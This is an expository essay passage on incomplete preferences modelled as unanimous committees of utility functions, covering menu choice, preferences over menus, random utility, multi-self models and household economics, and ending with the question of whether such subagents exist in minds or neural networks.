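The theorem takes the parts as given, and whether any of them are opposed depends on the split. In both splits in the last table, the two parts are positively correlated. But we can also split the same whole, with equal weights, into the part that orders plain 80% of the time and a balancing part, and these two are opposed. The first part is worse off for belonging to the whole, so this split fails the benefit requirement, but the theorem about Waluigi doesn't have that requirement.

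## Evidence that could narrow the committee down

Pairwise preferences determine a cone of utilities, but an observer can also watch what the agent picks from larger menus, which menus it likes to have, how often it picks each option, and how its purchases change with prices. Each of these can reveal committee members that pairwise preferences don't. To use this evidence, the observer must assume something about how the members reach a decision, because unanimity alone doesn't specify it.

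### Menus with three options

Suppose the agent may pick an option from a menu if and only if at least one committee member ranks it best or tied for best. The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed this rule for sets of probabilities and called it E-admissibility, with E for "expectation". For example, the menu might offer a pepperoni pizza, a mushroom pizza and a lottery with a 60% chance of a pizza with both toppings and a 40% chance of a plain one.

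| Option | Member 0 | Member 1/2 | Member 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60% both toppings, 40% plain | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

An agent with the committee {0, 1} never picks the lottery, but an agent with {0, 1/2, 1} can. The two committees agree on every pair of lotteries, so no pairwise comparison could have distinguished them.

De Bock and de Cooman explain in *A Desirability-Based Axiomatisation for Coherent Choice Functions* why menus carry more information than pairs. Rejecting an option means that something else on the menu is strictly better, but it doesn't identify which option that is. The committee {0, 1} rejects the lottery because each member prefers a different pizza to it. A list of pairwise preferences can't express that one of two options is better without specifying which.

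Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that choices from menus can distinguish any two different sets of probabilities when all committee members share one utility function. For each probability distribution p, they construct a menu that includes an option a. All the options have the same expected utility under p, but under any other distribution, some option beats a. So the agent may pick a exactly when p belongs to the agent's set.

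The theorem applies to the pizza committees too, because t behaves like a probability. Member t values a lottery at ta + (1 − t)b, where a and b are the chances of pepperoni and mushrooms. That is also the expected value of a bet that pays a with probability t and b otherwise. The menu that tests for member 0.3 has these options:

| Option | Value to member t | Member 0 | Member 0.3 | Member 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
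| 30% both toppings, otherwise plain | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Pepperoni | t | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 3/7 chance of mushroom, otherwise plain | 3(1 − t)/7 | 0.43 | 0.3 | 0 |

For members with t above 0.3, pepperoni beats the first option, and for members with t below 0.3, the last option beats it. So the agent may pick the first option only if the committee includes the member with t = 0.3.

Utilities in general need a slightly different menu. To test for a member u, the menu includes a lottery that gives every outcome some chance, along with nearby lotteries that have the same expected utility under u. These are chosen so that combinations of their differences from the starting lottery, with non-negative weights, produce every change that leaves expected utility under u the same. The starting lottery can then be best for another member only if all those changes also leave that member's expected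 utility the same, which makes its utilities a multiple of u's plus a constant. The multiple could be zero or negative in general, but it must be positive if some change benefits both u and every member of the committee. Menus then determine each member up to positive affine rescaling.

In practice an observer can't rely on exact ties. Raising the chance of both toppings in the first option from 30% to 31% gives the test some tolerance, because the agent may then pick that option whenever the committee has a member between about 0.277 and 0.31. A series of such menus could locate every member approximately, though it couldn't show whether a narrow range contains one member or several. The observer would also need to know every option the agent might pick, but each choice reveals only one. If the agent never picks the lottery in a hundred dinners, it may be that no member ranks it best, or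 that a member does but never determined the choice.

Rescaling a member or listing it twice doesn't change which options it ranks highest, so we can't use choices from menus to infer the members' scales or how many copies of each member there are.

### Should a committee be convex?

Oddly, {0, 1} rules out the 60% lottery. Both members assign the lottery a utility of 0.6 and a coin toss between the two pizzas only 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between its admissible options therefore does worse, by both members' standards, than if it had picked the lottery.

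We can avoid this by requiring committees to be convex, as Levi did. A committee with members 0 and 1 then also includes member 1/2, so the lottery becomes admissible. But {0, 1} and {0, 1/2, 1} both become the set of all t from 0 to 1, so we can use the menu to distinguish them only if we allow committees that aren't convex.

Seidenfeld and colleagues have a reason to allow sets of probabilities that leave out mixtures. Suppose every distribution in a set treats two events as independent. Mixing these distributions can make the events correlated, just as mixing the apple and bread members linked apples to rain. If we add the mixtures, information about one event can become valuable in a decision that depends only on the other. This doesn't show that the same should hold for tastes, where the case for leaving out mixtures seems weaker.

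If the lottery's chance of both toppings is only 40%, no pizza committee may pick it, convex or not, because every member values at least one of the pizzas at 0.5 or more. The coin toss between the pizzas is also better for every member. Evren describes a similar case in which Klaus books a restaurant for a guest without knowing whether she prefers meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant specialises in each, and a third serves both at lower quality. Klaus cannot rank any two of the restaurants, but picking one of the two specialists at random is better than picking the third. For a convex committee of the kind Evren studies, the options that some member ranks best are exactly those that no such randomisation beats.

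Other rules treat the 40% lottery differently. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues compare three rules in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, using an example with the same numbers. In the pizza version, the committee has every member from 0.25 to 0.75. E-admissibility allows only the two pizzas. Maximin selects only the lottery, because the lottery's lowest value is 0.4 and each pizza's is 0.25. Maximality rejects an option only if some single alternative is better for every member, so it allows all three. If this agent picks the lottery, it isn't following E-admissibility, and the tests for middle members don't apply to it.

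Peter Walley proved that E-admissibility and maximality coincide when the committee is closed and convex and the menu includes every mixture of its options. Maximality depends only on pairwise comparisons, so in this case the observer learns nothing new from larger menus.

### Strict preference and boundary members

The agent in *Why Subagents?* strictly prefers a change if at least one member gains and none loses. E-admissibility fits a more demanding definition of strict preference, in which every member must gain. Offered a mushroom pizza and a pizza with both toppings, the committee {0, 1} may pick the mushroom pizza under E-admissibility, because member 0 values the two equally. By the first definition, the agent would be choosing an option it considers strictly worse.

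Strict preference that requires every member to gain can show whether a committee includes the members at its boundary. Suppose the committee consists of all t strictly between 0 and 1, and every member gains when we add mushrooms to a pepperoni pizza. If we add member 1 to the committee, this strict preference disappears, because member 1 gains nothing. Weak preference under the unanimity rule doesn't change, because both committees have the same utility cone. But even this kind of strict preference can't show whether the members in between are on the committee, because any change that benefits the members at both ends also benefits them.

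It also doesn't help with finite committees, which always include their boundary. Evren showed that if a closed and bounded committee has this kind of strict preference, and every member assigns utility 0 to one fixed lottery and 1 to another, the preference determines the members only up to mixtures and limits.

When members differ in more than one respect, strict preferences between pairs may not determine which boundary points belong to the committee either. In an example by Schervish and colleagues, there are three possible states, and the committee's probability distributions fill a triangle except for some points. On the side between corners B and C, the committee includes every point from B up to a point D, but not D itself or anything from D to C.

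Adding D would not change any strict preference between two bets. It could change one only if the difference between the bets were zero at D and positive throughout the original committee. But a straight line that touches a triangle partway along a side without entering the triangle must run along the whole side, so the difference would also be zero between B and D, where the committee already has members.

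A menu of three bets does reveal D, which gives the states probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4.

| Bet | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected value at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Third | −1.8 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Under every distribution on the original committee, at least one of the first two bets is worth more than the third. Under D, all three are worth the same, so the agent may pick the third bet exactly when D is on the committee.

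### Choosing a menu in advance

Someone who books a restaurant today and orders next week makes a different kind of choice. The economist David Kreps showed in 1979 that a taste for flexibility can reveal uncertainty about one's later preferences. If an agent would rather have a menu with pepperoni and mushroom pizzas than a menu with only one of them, it acts as if it doesn't yet know which it will want. Kreps valued a menu x at

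V(x) = Σ max U(b, s),

where s runs over the possible later tastes, U(b, s) is the utility of item b for taste s, and the maximum is over the items on the menu. Each taste picks its favourite item, and the agent adds up the results.

When the items are sure outcomes, many lists of tastes can fit the same ranking of menus. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* illustrates this with an agent that has three possible items, say Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, and always prefers a longer menu. The tastes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) fit this ranking, and so do (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (1, 0, 2).

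| Menu | Value with the first list | Value with the second list |
|---|---|---|
| Any one city | 1 | 3 |
| Any two cities | 2 | 5 |
| All three cities | 3 | 6 |

Used as committees, both lists also represent the traveller who ranks no two different lotteries, so pairwise preferences couldn't separate them either.

Menus of lotteries can narrow the committee down. For example, a menu might offer Amsterdam for certain or a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff. Adding a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff leaves the menu's value at 2 under the first list, because no taste on that list gives the new option a higher value than the best existing one. Under the second list, the menu's value rises from 4.5 to 5, because the taste (1, 0, 2) values the new option at 1.5 and each of the others at 1.

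Dekel and colleagues proved that a finite list is unique if each taste is an expected-utility preference and makes a difference to some menu. An infinite list is unique up to limits. Such a list exists if the agent has a complete and continuous ranking of menus, isn't indifferent among all of them, and doesn't care about being able to randomise over the items.

To see why the list is unique, suppose that one list contains a taste that the other lacks. Consider a menu of all the lotteries whose utility stays below a certain level for each taste in either list, and a larger menu without the limit for the extra taste. Only the extra taste can have a different best result in the two menus, so the list without it implies that the agent is indifferent between them. Dekel and colleagues show that the extra taste would then never affect any choice of menu, which contradicts the assumption that it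 does. In the pizza example, adding the 60% lottery to a menu of pepperoni and mushroom raises the best result for taste 1/2 from 0.5 to 0.6 but doesn't change it for tastes 0 and 1.

Unlike the agent in the earlier sections, this agent can rank any two menus, including menus with one item. Under Kreps's formula with tastes 0 and 1, it is indifferent between a menu with only pepperoni and a menu with only mushroom, whereas Wentworth's agent leaves the two pizzas unranked. To apply the theorem to Wentworth's agent, we would have to assume that its committee members are tastes that might later determine its choices, and that it can already weigh them against each other when it chooses a menu.

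If we accept this, preferences over menus can also show which tastes the agent wants to restrain. A dieter may prefer a menu without cake because a later taste would lead them to choose it. The formula gives that taste a negative weight. Dekel and colleagues show that preferences over menus of lotteries determine the sign of each weight. When the items are sure outcomes, the same taste can have a positive weight in one list and a negative weight in another that fits equally well.

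The sizes of the weights still can't be determined, for the same reason that a member's probability of rain can't. A lower value for pepperoni can offset a higher probability of wanting it, leaving V the same. Dekel and colleagues suggest a similar remedy, using money. If a dollar is worth the same to the agent whatever it turns out to want for dinner, the probabilities become unique.

The result also depends on the assumption that later tastes maximise expected utility. Dekel and colleagues point out that one later taste that violates this assumption can produce a ranking of menus that appears to come from several tastes that satisfy it. An observer who wrongly made the assumption would count several committee members where there was only one. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues later published a corrigendum that strengthened the axioms for two of their more specific representations. The correction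 concerns which rankings have such a representation, not whether the tastes in it are unique.

### How often each member decides

Suppose the agent lets a randomly drawn member make each choice, instead of having the members vote. An observer who sees many choices can then learn which members there are and how often each one decides. For example, suppose members 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 decide 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, respectively. The agent repeatedly chooses between pepperoni and a lottery that gives both toppings with probability x and plain otherwise. Member t picks pepperoni when t is above x.

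| Chance x of both toppings | How often the agent picks pepperoni |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 100% |
| Between 0.2 and 0.5 | 50% |
| Between 0.5 and 0.9 | 20% |
| Above 0.9 | 0% |

Each drop occurs at a member's t, and its size is that member's share of the decisions. Member 0.5 is redundant under unanimity, but here it is as easy to detect as the other two.

In *Random Expected Utility* (2006), Gul and Pesendorfer worked out which choice frequencies can arise in this way. Adding options to a menu must never make the agent more likely to pick one that was already there. The agent must never pick a lottery that is a mixture of others on the menu, and the frequencies must satisfy a form of independence. Gul and Pesendorfer also proved that the frequencies determine the distribution of utility functions, up to positive affine rescaling.

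*On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) gives a short proof for money prizes, where all members agree on the worst and best prizes, so we can set the utilities of those prizes to 0 and 1. The observer offers choices between a lottery that gives every prize some chance and small variations of that lottery. The choice frequencies give the probability that a particular weighted sum of a member's utilities falls below a particular number. By varying the comparison, the observer learns the distribution of every such weighted sum. Together, these distributions determine the joint distribution of the utilities, by the Cramér–Wold theorem.

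Unlike the thresholds for single toppings, the joint distribution shows which values belong to the same member. Suppose two members each make half of the agent's choices between a coin toss for pepperoni or mushroom and a 40% chance of both toppings. The agent picks the coin toss half the time if the members value pepperoni and mushroom at (0.2, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.8), but always picks it if they value them at (0.2, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.3).

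Choices among sure outcomes alone generally don't determine a unique distribution. Lin credits Peter Fishburn (1998) with demonstrating this, and the earlier committees that pair mushroom with either tea or coffee are an example. If each member decides half the time, no menu of sure outcomes distinguishes the two committees. Both choose each pizza half the time from any menu with both pizzas, always choose the pizza from a menu with one pizza, and choose each drink half the time from a menu with only the two drinks.

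A choice between lotteries can narrow the committee down. With the same utilities as before (0 and 1 for the drinks, 2 and 3 for the pizzas), suppose the agent chooses between a lottery with a 51% chance of pepperoni and a 49% chance of tea, and a coin toss between mushroom and coffee. If the member who prefers mushroom also prefers tea, the two members value the first lottery at 1.51 and 1.53 and the coin toss at 1.5, so the agent always picks the first lottery. If the member who prefers mushroom prefers coffee instead, that member favors the coin toss and the other favors the first lottery.

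A finite committee always has ties in some menus, since each member is indifferent between some lotteries, and the choice frequencies then depend on how the member breaks them. The supplement to Gul and Pesendorfer's paper extends the analysis to such cases. Lin avoids the problem by assuming that the observer sees every option the deciding member ranks best, which is more than most real data would show.

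The distribution of members can be unique even if they don't maximise expected utility, but this depends on the model. Lin found that it is still unique if members are averse to disappointment as in Gul's 1991 model, which describes each member by their utilities and one extra number. Under weighted expected utility, which lets some prizes count for more than their probabilities, the distribution is unique with three prizes but not with four or more. According to *Random Non-Expected Utility* (2020), a distribution of members who maximise expected utility and a distribution of members who don't can produce the same frequencies, so the frequencies alone can't always confirm the expected-utility assumption that makes the members identifiable.

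The assumption that a random member decides also needs support. If the agent with members 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 instead tosses a fair coin whenever its members disagree, it picks pepperoni half the time for every x between 0.2 and 0.9. An observer who assumed random members would infer that members 0.2 and 0.9 each decide half the time, and would miss member 0.5. Offering a larger menu of pepperoni, mushroom and a coin toss between them could expose the mistake, because neither 0.2 nor 0.9 would ever choose the toss, but an agent that picks at random among unranked options sometimes would.

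Even under the right assumption, an observer can't detect duplicate members from choice frequencies. Two identical members who each decide 10% of the time produce the same frequencies as one who decides 20% of the time. The observer also needs to know that the choices come from one agent, because a population of people with stable but different tastes could produce the same frequencies.

### Models with multiple selves

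Some economists use several preferences to explain choices that look irrational. Suppose a traveller picks Amsterdam over Bangkok, Bangkok over Cardiff and Cardiff over Amsterdam, but picks Amsterdam when all three are available. No single ranking fits these choices, and E-admissibility can't explain them either if each one shows the only option the traveller might pick. Under E-admissibility, an option that the agent rejects from a small menu stays rejected when the menu grows, but this traveller rejects Amsterdam when the only alternative is Cardiff and picks it when Bangkok is also available.

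Three selves who vote can explain the choices. Each self gives an option one point, multiplied by the self's weight, for every other option on the menu that the self ranks lower.

| Self's ranking, best first | Weight |
|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff | 0.4 |
| Bangkok, Cardiff, Amsterdam | 0.3 |
| Cardiff, Amsterdam, Bangkok | 0.3 |

Amsterdam beats Bangkok by 0.7 to 0.3, Bangkok beats Cardiff by the same margin, and Cardiff beats Amsterdam by 0.6 to 0.4. With all three available, Amsterdam gets 1.1 points, Bangkok 1 and Cardiff 0.9.

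But these selves aren't the only ones that fit. We can add a fourth with the ranking Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam, and increase the first self's weight by the weight of the new one. The two additions have opposite rankings, so together they give every option on a menu the same number of points and leave the choices unchanged. Green and Hojman (2007) accept this ambiguity in *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*. They explain choices as a compromise among conflicting preferences, describe all the sets of preferences that could produce the observed choices, and use these sets to bound how much a change helps or harms the person.

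The voting rule alone does little to restrict the agent's choices. In *Monotonic Aggregation of Preferences and the Rationalization of Choice Functions* (Green and Hojman, 2015), the selves are strict rankings with weights. The rule must treat all options alike, satisfy a continuity condition and be monotonic, meaning that if some selves move the chosen option up in their rankings and nothing else changes, the agent still chooses it. Green and Hojman proved that almost every such rule can produce any pattern of choices, given suitable selves and weights. So even if we know the rule, the agent's choices usually can't refute the claim that selves produced them.

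*Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) reaches a similar conclusion. Even a researcher with a complete theory of how the selves combine their preferences typically can't test it without limiting the number of selves. Ambrus and Rozen measure irrationality by counting violations of the principle that removing an unchosen option shouldn't change the agent's choice. The traveller violates it by switching from Amsterdam to Cardiff when Bangkok is no longer available. They find a linear relationship between the number of selves and the choice patterns that a rule is guaranteed to explain.

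Limiting the number of selves makes the theory testable. According to Green and Hojman, models with two selves and three options can explain the "compromise effect", in which adding an extreme option makes a middle one more attractive, but they can't explain cycles. Under the points rule, for instance, the self with more weight decides every choice between two options, so those choices follow its ranking and can't form a cycle. The traveller's cycle therefore rules out two selves, but it doesn't favour three over four. Anyone who believes in a particular number of selves needs a reason beyond the choices themselves.

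### Households

Economists face the same problem with families when they can see what a household buys but not who wanted it. In *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori (1998) assumed only that a household never passes up a chance to make one member better off without harming another. In the usual model, such a household maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities, and the weights can change with prices and income.

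Their test uses the Slutsky matrix, which lists how purchases of each good respond to each price when the household receives just enough money to afford what it bought before. If a household acts like one person with fixed preferences, the matrix is symmetric. The effect of the price of tea on coffee purchases equals the effect of the price of coffee on tea purchases. With two members, a price change can also shift the weight from one to the other. This adds a second term:

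S = Σ + abᵀ,

where Σ is symmetric, a lists how purchases respond to a shift in the weight, and b lists how the weight responds to each price. The added matrix has rank one at most, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row. With n members there are n − 1 independent weights, so the added matrix has rank n − 1 at most.

A test for two members requires at least five goods, because with fewer goods any departure from symmetry fits the formula. In Canadian spending data, Browning and Chiappori found that single people's purchases were consistent with a symmetric matrix, while couples' purchases weren't but did pass the test for two members.

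The rank gives only a minimum number of members, because the test relies on prices changing the balance of power and so counts only members whose influence varies independently. If two people's weights never change, the household maximises one fixed weighted sum and behaves like a single person, however much they disagree.

Chiappori and Ivar Ekeland (2009), in *The Microeconomics of Efficient Group Behavior*, showed that household purchases alone generally don't determine the members' preferences or how the household decides. But if each member has at least one good that they don't consume, the purchases almost always determine how well off each member is at different prices and incomes, apart from the scale of each member's utility. If only one person in a couple drinks coffee, its price can affect the other person only through the couple's budget and how they divide it. How their other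 purchases change with the price of coffee therefore gives information about that division.

The economist has to know in advance who in the household doesn't drink coffee, which a survey can show. It is hard to say what the corresponding fact would be for a single diner whose committee members are utility functions. The diner eats the whole pizza, and we can't say that a member doesn't depend on mushrooms until we know which utility functions are on the committee.

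## Whether the committee members are real

An economist studying a household knows it has members before looking at what it buys. For a single diner, the only evidence of committee members so far is that unanimity among certain utility functions reproduces the diner's preferences. Wentworth takes this as support for the idea that people contain subagents. Others see the committee as a summary of behaviour, treat the whole utility cone as the agent's utility, or look for subagents only among the extreme members.

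### From markets to minds

Wentworth's argument in *Why Subagents?* starts from financial markets, where the members are actual traders. Markets are hard to exploit, yet a market generally has no utility function, because its behaviour depends on how wealth is divided among the traders. If trading shifts wealth from one trader to another, the market may respond differently to the same offer, even at the same prices.

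Wentworth fits this dependence on history into a ranking by splitting states in two. In his example, someone prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. "New York from Washington" and "New York from Philadelphia" become separate options, and the person has no preference between them because they can't move directly from one to the other. A market likewise never chooses between two divisions of the same wealth, because the traders won't spontaneously give their wealth to one another. The market accepts an outside offer if the traders can share out the results so that none of them loses, which means each trader has a real veto.

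Human choices also depend on history, so Wentworth proposes that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee. He sees this as a theoretical basis for the idea that people have many negotiating subagents. As a test, he imagines an AI that calculates a person's preferences from a complete map of the connections in their brain. He would bet that it would find several optimisers with different utilities rather than a single one, though he suspects that neither picture is complete. The same question arises for trained neural networks.

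A market's preferences could identify its traders, but only if we can describe outcomes by what each trader holds. Suppose we know the market's preferences over lotteries with such outcomes, and each trader cares only about their own holdings. Since the market deals with outsiders, one trader can gain while the others' holdings stay the same, so no trader's utility function is a weighted sum of the others'. All the traders can also gain at once. Together, these two facts make the traders the unique smallest committee. But describing the outcomes this way requires a list of the traders, and nobody has such a list for a mind. Even complete information about a mind's preferences over lotteries determines only the utility cone.

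### One evaluator with a margin for doubt

A committee can also describe an agent that has no members. Suppose a diner has a single utility function, that of member 1/2. A change that shifts the chance of pepperoni by Δa and the chance of mushrooms by Δb raises this diner's expected utility by ½(Δa + Δb). The diner is unsure how to compare the toppings, so it accepts a change only if the gain covers a margin that grows with the difference between the two shifts:

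½(Δa + Δb) ≥ ½|Δa − Δb|.

The left side minus the right side equals the smaller of Δa and Δb, so the diner accepts a change exactly when neither chance falls. These are the preferences of the committee {0, 1}, even though no part of the diner cares only about mushrooms. Swapping mushroom for pepperoni gives a gain of 0, which is less than the margin of 1, so the diner refuses. Adding pepperoni to a mushroom pizza gives a gain of 0.5, which equals the margin, so the diner accepts. If we replace the ½ on the right with another number d, the diner has the preferences of the committee {½ − d, ½ + d}. For example, d = 1/6 gives {1/3, 2/3}.

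On the as-if reading, a committee is a description that reproduces an agent's choices without explaining how the agent makes them. An agent may leave options unranked because it lacks information or computing power. We can model it as a committee, but that doesn't imply that it contains several agents, as a committee of people does. Every reflexive and transitive ranking of sure outcomes can be represented by some committee, so the existence of one is no evidence of subagents.

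The predictions also depend more on the unanimity rule than on whether a person has parts. Parts that vote by majority can produce cyclic preferences, which a unanimous committee cannot produce. One commenter on *Why Subagents?* suggested that a majority or plurality of subagents might decide what reaches a person's awareness. Another replied that only some subagents are strong enough to block a given decision, and that the process looks like unanimity if we ignore the rest.

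Limited blocking power can produce preferences that no committee represents. Suppose members 0 and 1 can each block a change only if it would lower their utility by more than 0.2. The agent then refuses to swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. But it accepts moving 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, since this lowers member 0's utility by only 0.1. Ten such changes lead from mushroom to pepperoni, and ten more in the other direction lead back, so the agent's preferences aren't transitive.

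Natural selection might explain why a system that behaves like a committee would actually contain one. Wentworth expects selection to favour systems that are hard to exploit. If a system consists of utility maximisers with vetoes, a random change to one of them still leaves a system of utility maximisers with vetoes, whereas a random change to some other mechanism might make its preferences cyclic. Designs that are hard to exploit might therefore evolve more easily among real committees.

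The diner with the margin is a counterexample, at least for small changes. If we change d or the weights of the toppings in the diner's utility function, some committee still represents the resulting preferences, as long as d isn't negative. Changing the form of the rule, such as by making the margin depend on the square of the difference, might lead the diner to accept many small steps whose combined effect it would refuse. But replacing unanimity with majority rule can have a similar effect in a real committee.

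### Representation and reality

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about beliefs. Representation theorems show that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, the agent acts as if it maximised expected utility with some set of probabilities. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that violate the laws of probability.

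In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott works through a version of Zynda's example in which 9p + 1 replaces each probability p. Someone who thought rain was 80% likely now has degrees of belief of 8.2 in rain, 2.8 in dry weather and 10 in one or the other. Unlike probabilities, these don't add up, since 8.2 + 2.8 is 11. But suppose the agent also values options differently, multiplying each outcome's utility by the degree of belief in that outcome and then subtracting the utility. A basket of food worth 1 if it rains, and nothing otherwise, then has a value of 8.2 − 1 = 7.2 instead of 0.8. Every option's value is nine times what it was, so the agent's preferences are the same. The probabilities are unique only if we assume the ordinary expected-utility rule, just as the utility cone is unique only if we assume unanimity.

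In *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argued that even a unique representation need not be true. For example, we can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, even though it is not human. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still chooses what keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe his state of mind.

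Connecting the representation to the mind requires the further assumption that people have the beliefs and desires the theorem assigns to them. Meacham and Weisberg think the evidence is against this as an empirical claim about people. Many people would drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, which is hard to reconcile with maximising expected utility. We could instead define beliefs and desires as whatever the theorem assigns. The assumption is then true by definition, but it may have little to do with beliefs and desires in the ordinary sense.

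The literal reading of committees faces the same dilemma and an additional problem. Meacham and Weisberg could grant that the theorem determines one set of probabilities and one utility function, apart from scale. But even if we define an agent's subagents as the members of its committee, the agent's preference doesn't determine whether those members are {0, 1} or {0, 0.3, 1}.

Some representations differ only in notation. Elliott compares beliefs to lengths, which we can measure on a scale where the lengths of two parts add up to the length of the whole, or on one where they multiply. We would have to rewrite physical laws to suit the second scale, but the physical facts would be the same. In Elliott's account, two theories are equivalent if we can convert one into the other by transforming each independent component separately, without changing the resulting preferences. Zynda's alternative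 passes this test, but state-dependent utility doesn't, because it allows preferences that the original theory rules out.

By a similar standard, rescaling a member's utilities changes only the notation. For anyone who thinks the members are real, adding member 0.3 to {0, 1} changes more than the notation, because rescaling members one at a time cannot turn two members into three. The two committees are equivalent for what Elliott calls constructivists, who think that such representations only describe patterns in preferences.

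### The whole cone as the agent's utility

Aryal avoids choosing a committee by treating the cone itself as the agent's utility. The preferences determine the cone, and single utility functions are only "shadows" of it. Any assignment of numbers that respects the agent's ranking corresponds to exactly one linear way of valuing the trades in Aryal's ledger. Aryal therefore treats incompleteness as a feature of the cone's shape rather than a defect in the agent.

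The non-uniqueness of committees is no problem for this view, but the cone can't be a list of subagents, because the cone of {0, 1} contains every member from 0 to 1, and it would be odd to conclude that a diner has infinitely many subagents.

The cone represents the changes the agent accepts. It also depends on whether we ask only about pizzas the agent would get for certain or include lotteries, even though the agent is the same in both cases. Several people who must agree on a pizza can have the same cone as one diner with a margin for doubt, so we can accept Aryal's view and still wonder whether the agent is a group or a single diner.

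### A moderate whom unanimity hides

When a unique smallest committee exists, its members are the natural candidates for real subagents. Suppose an agent contains finitely many expected-utility maximisers, each with a veto, and some change would benefit them all. Every finite committee that represents the agent's preferences includes the extreme members, so the real committee must include them too. If an agent with the preferences of {0, 1} works this way, one part of it cares only about mushrooms and another only about pepperoni.

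The real committee may also have other members. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo are sharing a pizza and change their order only if nobody objects. Ana has the utilities of member 0, Ben those of member 1 and Cleo those of member 1/2. Cleo objects when the chances of pepperoni and mushrooms fall in total. If proposals are equally likely to shift the two chances in any direction, Ana, Ben and Cleo each object to half of them. But the total can't fall unless at least one of the chances falls, so whenever Cleo objects, Ana or Ben objects too. An observer who saw only the group's preferences and listed its extreme members would therefore miss Cleo.

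The list can also include members that don't exist. The diner with the margin for doubt has the same extreme members as the three friends, but decides using one utility function and a margin.

This reading is even less plausible when there are many extreme members. In the earlier example of ten dishes, the smallest committee had 1,024 members, and the number doubles with each added dish. With 37 dishes, the smallest committee has more members than a human brain has neurons (about 86 billion), so the members couldn't each have neurons of their own. An agent could produce the same preferences by storing 74 numbers, a lowest and a highest utility for each dish.

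### Contracts between members

In 2019 Wentworth saw nothing inherently wrong with incomplete preferences. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell withdrew this claim and argued that the members of a committee can usually do better by making a contract. In their example, John and David share a pizza and change it only when both agree.

| Utility for | Sausage | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy | Cheese |
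|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| David | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. Under the contract, each gives up his veto.

A simplified case shows how the contract helps. Suppose John and David start with mushroom or anchovy, with equal probability, and receive one offer. If they have mushroom, the offer is anchovy, and if they have anchovy, the offer is pepperoni. Without the contract, they refuse both offers. With it, they accept and end up with anchovy or pepperoni. The chance of anchovy is still one half, but the other half is now pepperoni instead of mushroom. David's expected utility rises from 2 to 2.5 and John's from 1.5 to 2.

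If they start with anchovy three quarters of the time, the same contract lowers David's expected utility from 2.5 to 2.25. The solution in *Why Not Subagents?* is to randomise. If David gives up his veto with probability only one third, the chance of anchovy stays at three quarters and the remaining quarter shifts from mushroom to pepperoni. Each then gains 0.25 in expected utility.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that such an improvement is possible whenever preferences are "strongly incomplete", meaning that the agent prefers some option B to another option A but doesn't rank a third option C against either. In the example, C is anchovy. If preferences aren't strongly incomplete, a utility function describes them, provided we treat unranked pairs as ties.

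By this definition, the agent from 2019 isn't strongly incomplete when it compares only sure pizzas, because pepperoni and mushroom are its only unranked pair. We can give plain a utility of 0, each single topping 1 and both toppings 2. With lotteries, the agent is strongly incomplete, because it doesn't rank mushroom against pepperoni or against a gamble with a 90% chance of pepperoni and a 10% chance of both toppings, which it prefers to pepperoni.

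The benefit of a contract doesn't depend on which committee we choose. The contract shifts probability from one option to another that the agent prefers, so every committee that represents the agent's preferences would approve. The agent may not need members at all, since *Why Not Subagents?* allows that a designer, evolution or a training process could complete the preferences. But when several contracts are possible, the one that the members would agree on can depend on which committee we choose, as in voting and bargaining.

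A contract can also make the pair's preferences look like those of one person with ordinary tastes. Once John and David have both given up their vetoes, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. The sum of their utilities gives the same order, with 5 for pepperoni, 4 for anchovy and 3 for mushroom. So does any weighted average that gives John between one third and two thirds of the weight. Incomplete preferences are therefore weak evidence of subagents, because subagents that can make binding agreements may have complete preferences as a group, and an agent without subagents may have incomplete preferences anyway.

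Wentworth and Lorell present their argument as a sketch and list several problems with it. The members ignore the future when they respond to an offer but consider it when they sign the contract. They also have to agree about which offers are likely. If John and David disagree, there may be no probabilities for giving up the vetoes that suit them both, although a bet between them might help. Either contracts have already made financial markets act like a single agent, or someone could earn money by arranging the missing contracts.

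### Looking inside the agent

Internal evidence could distinguish between mechanisms that produce the same preferences, but finding a member's utilities inside a system isn't enough to show that the member is real. If a system represents the chance a of pepperoni and the chance b of mushrooms, an observer can calculate member t's expected utility, ta + (1 − t)b, for any t. Someone who found member 0.3's expected utilities in a brain scan or a neural network might therefore have found only a and b.

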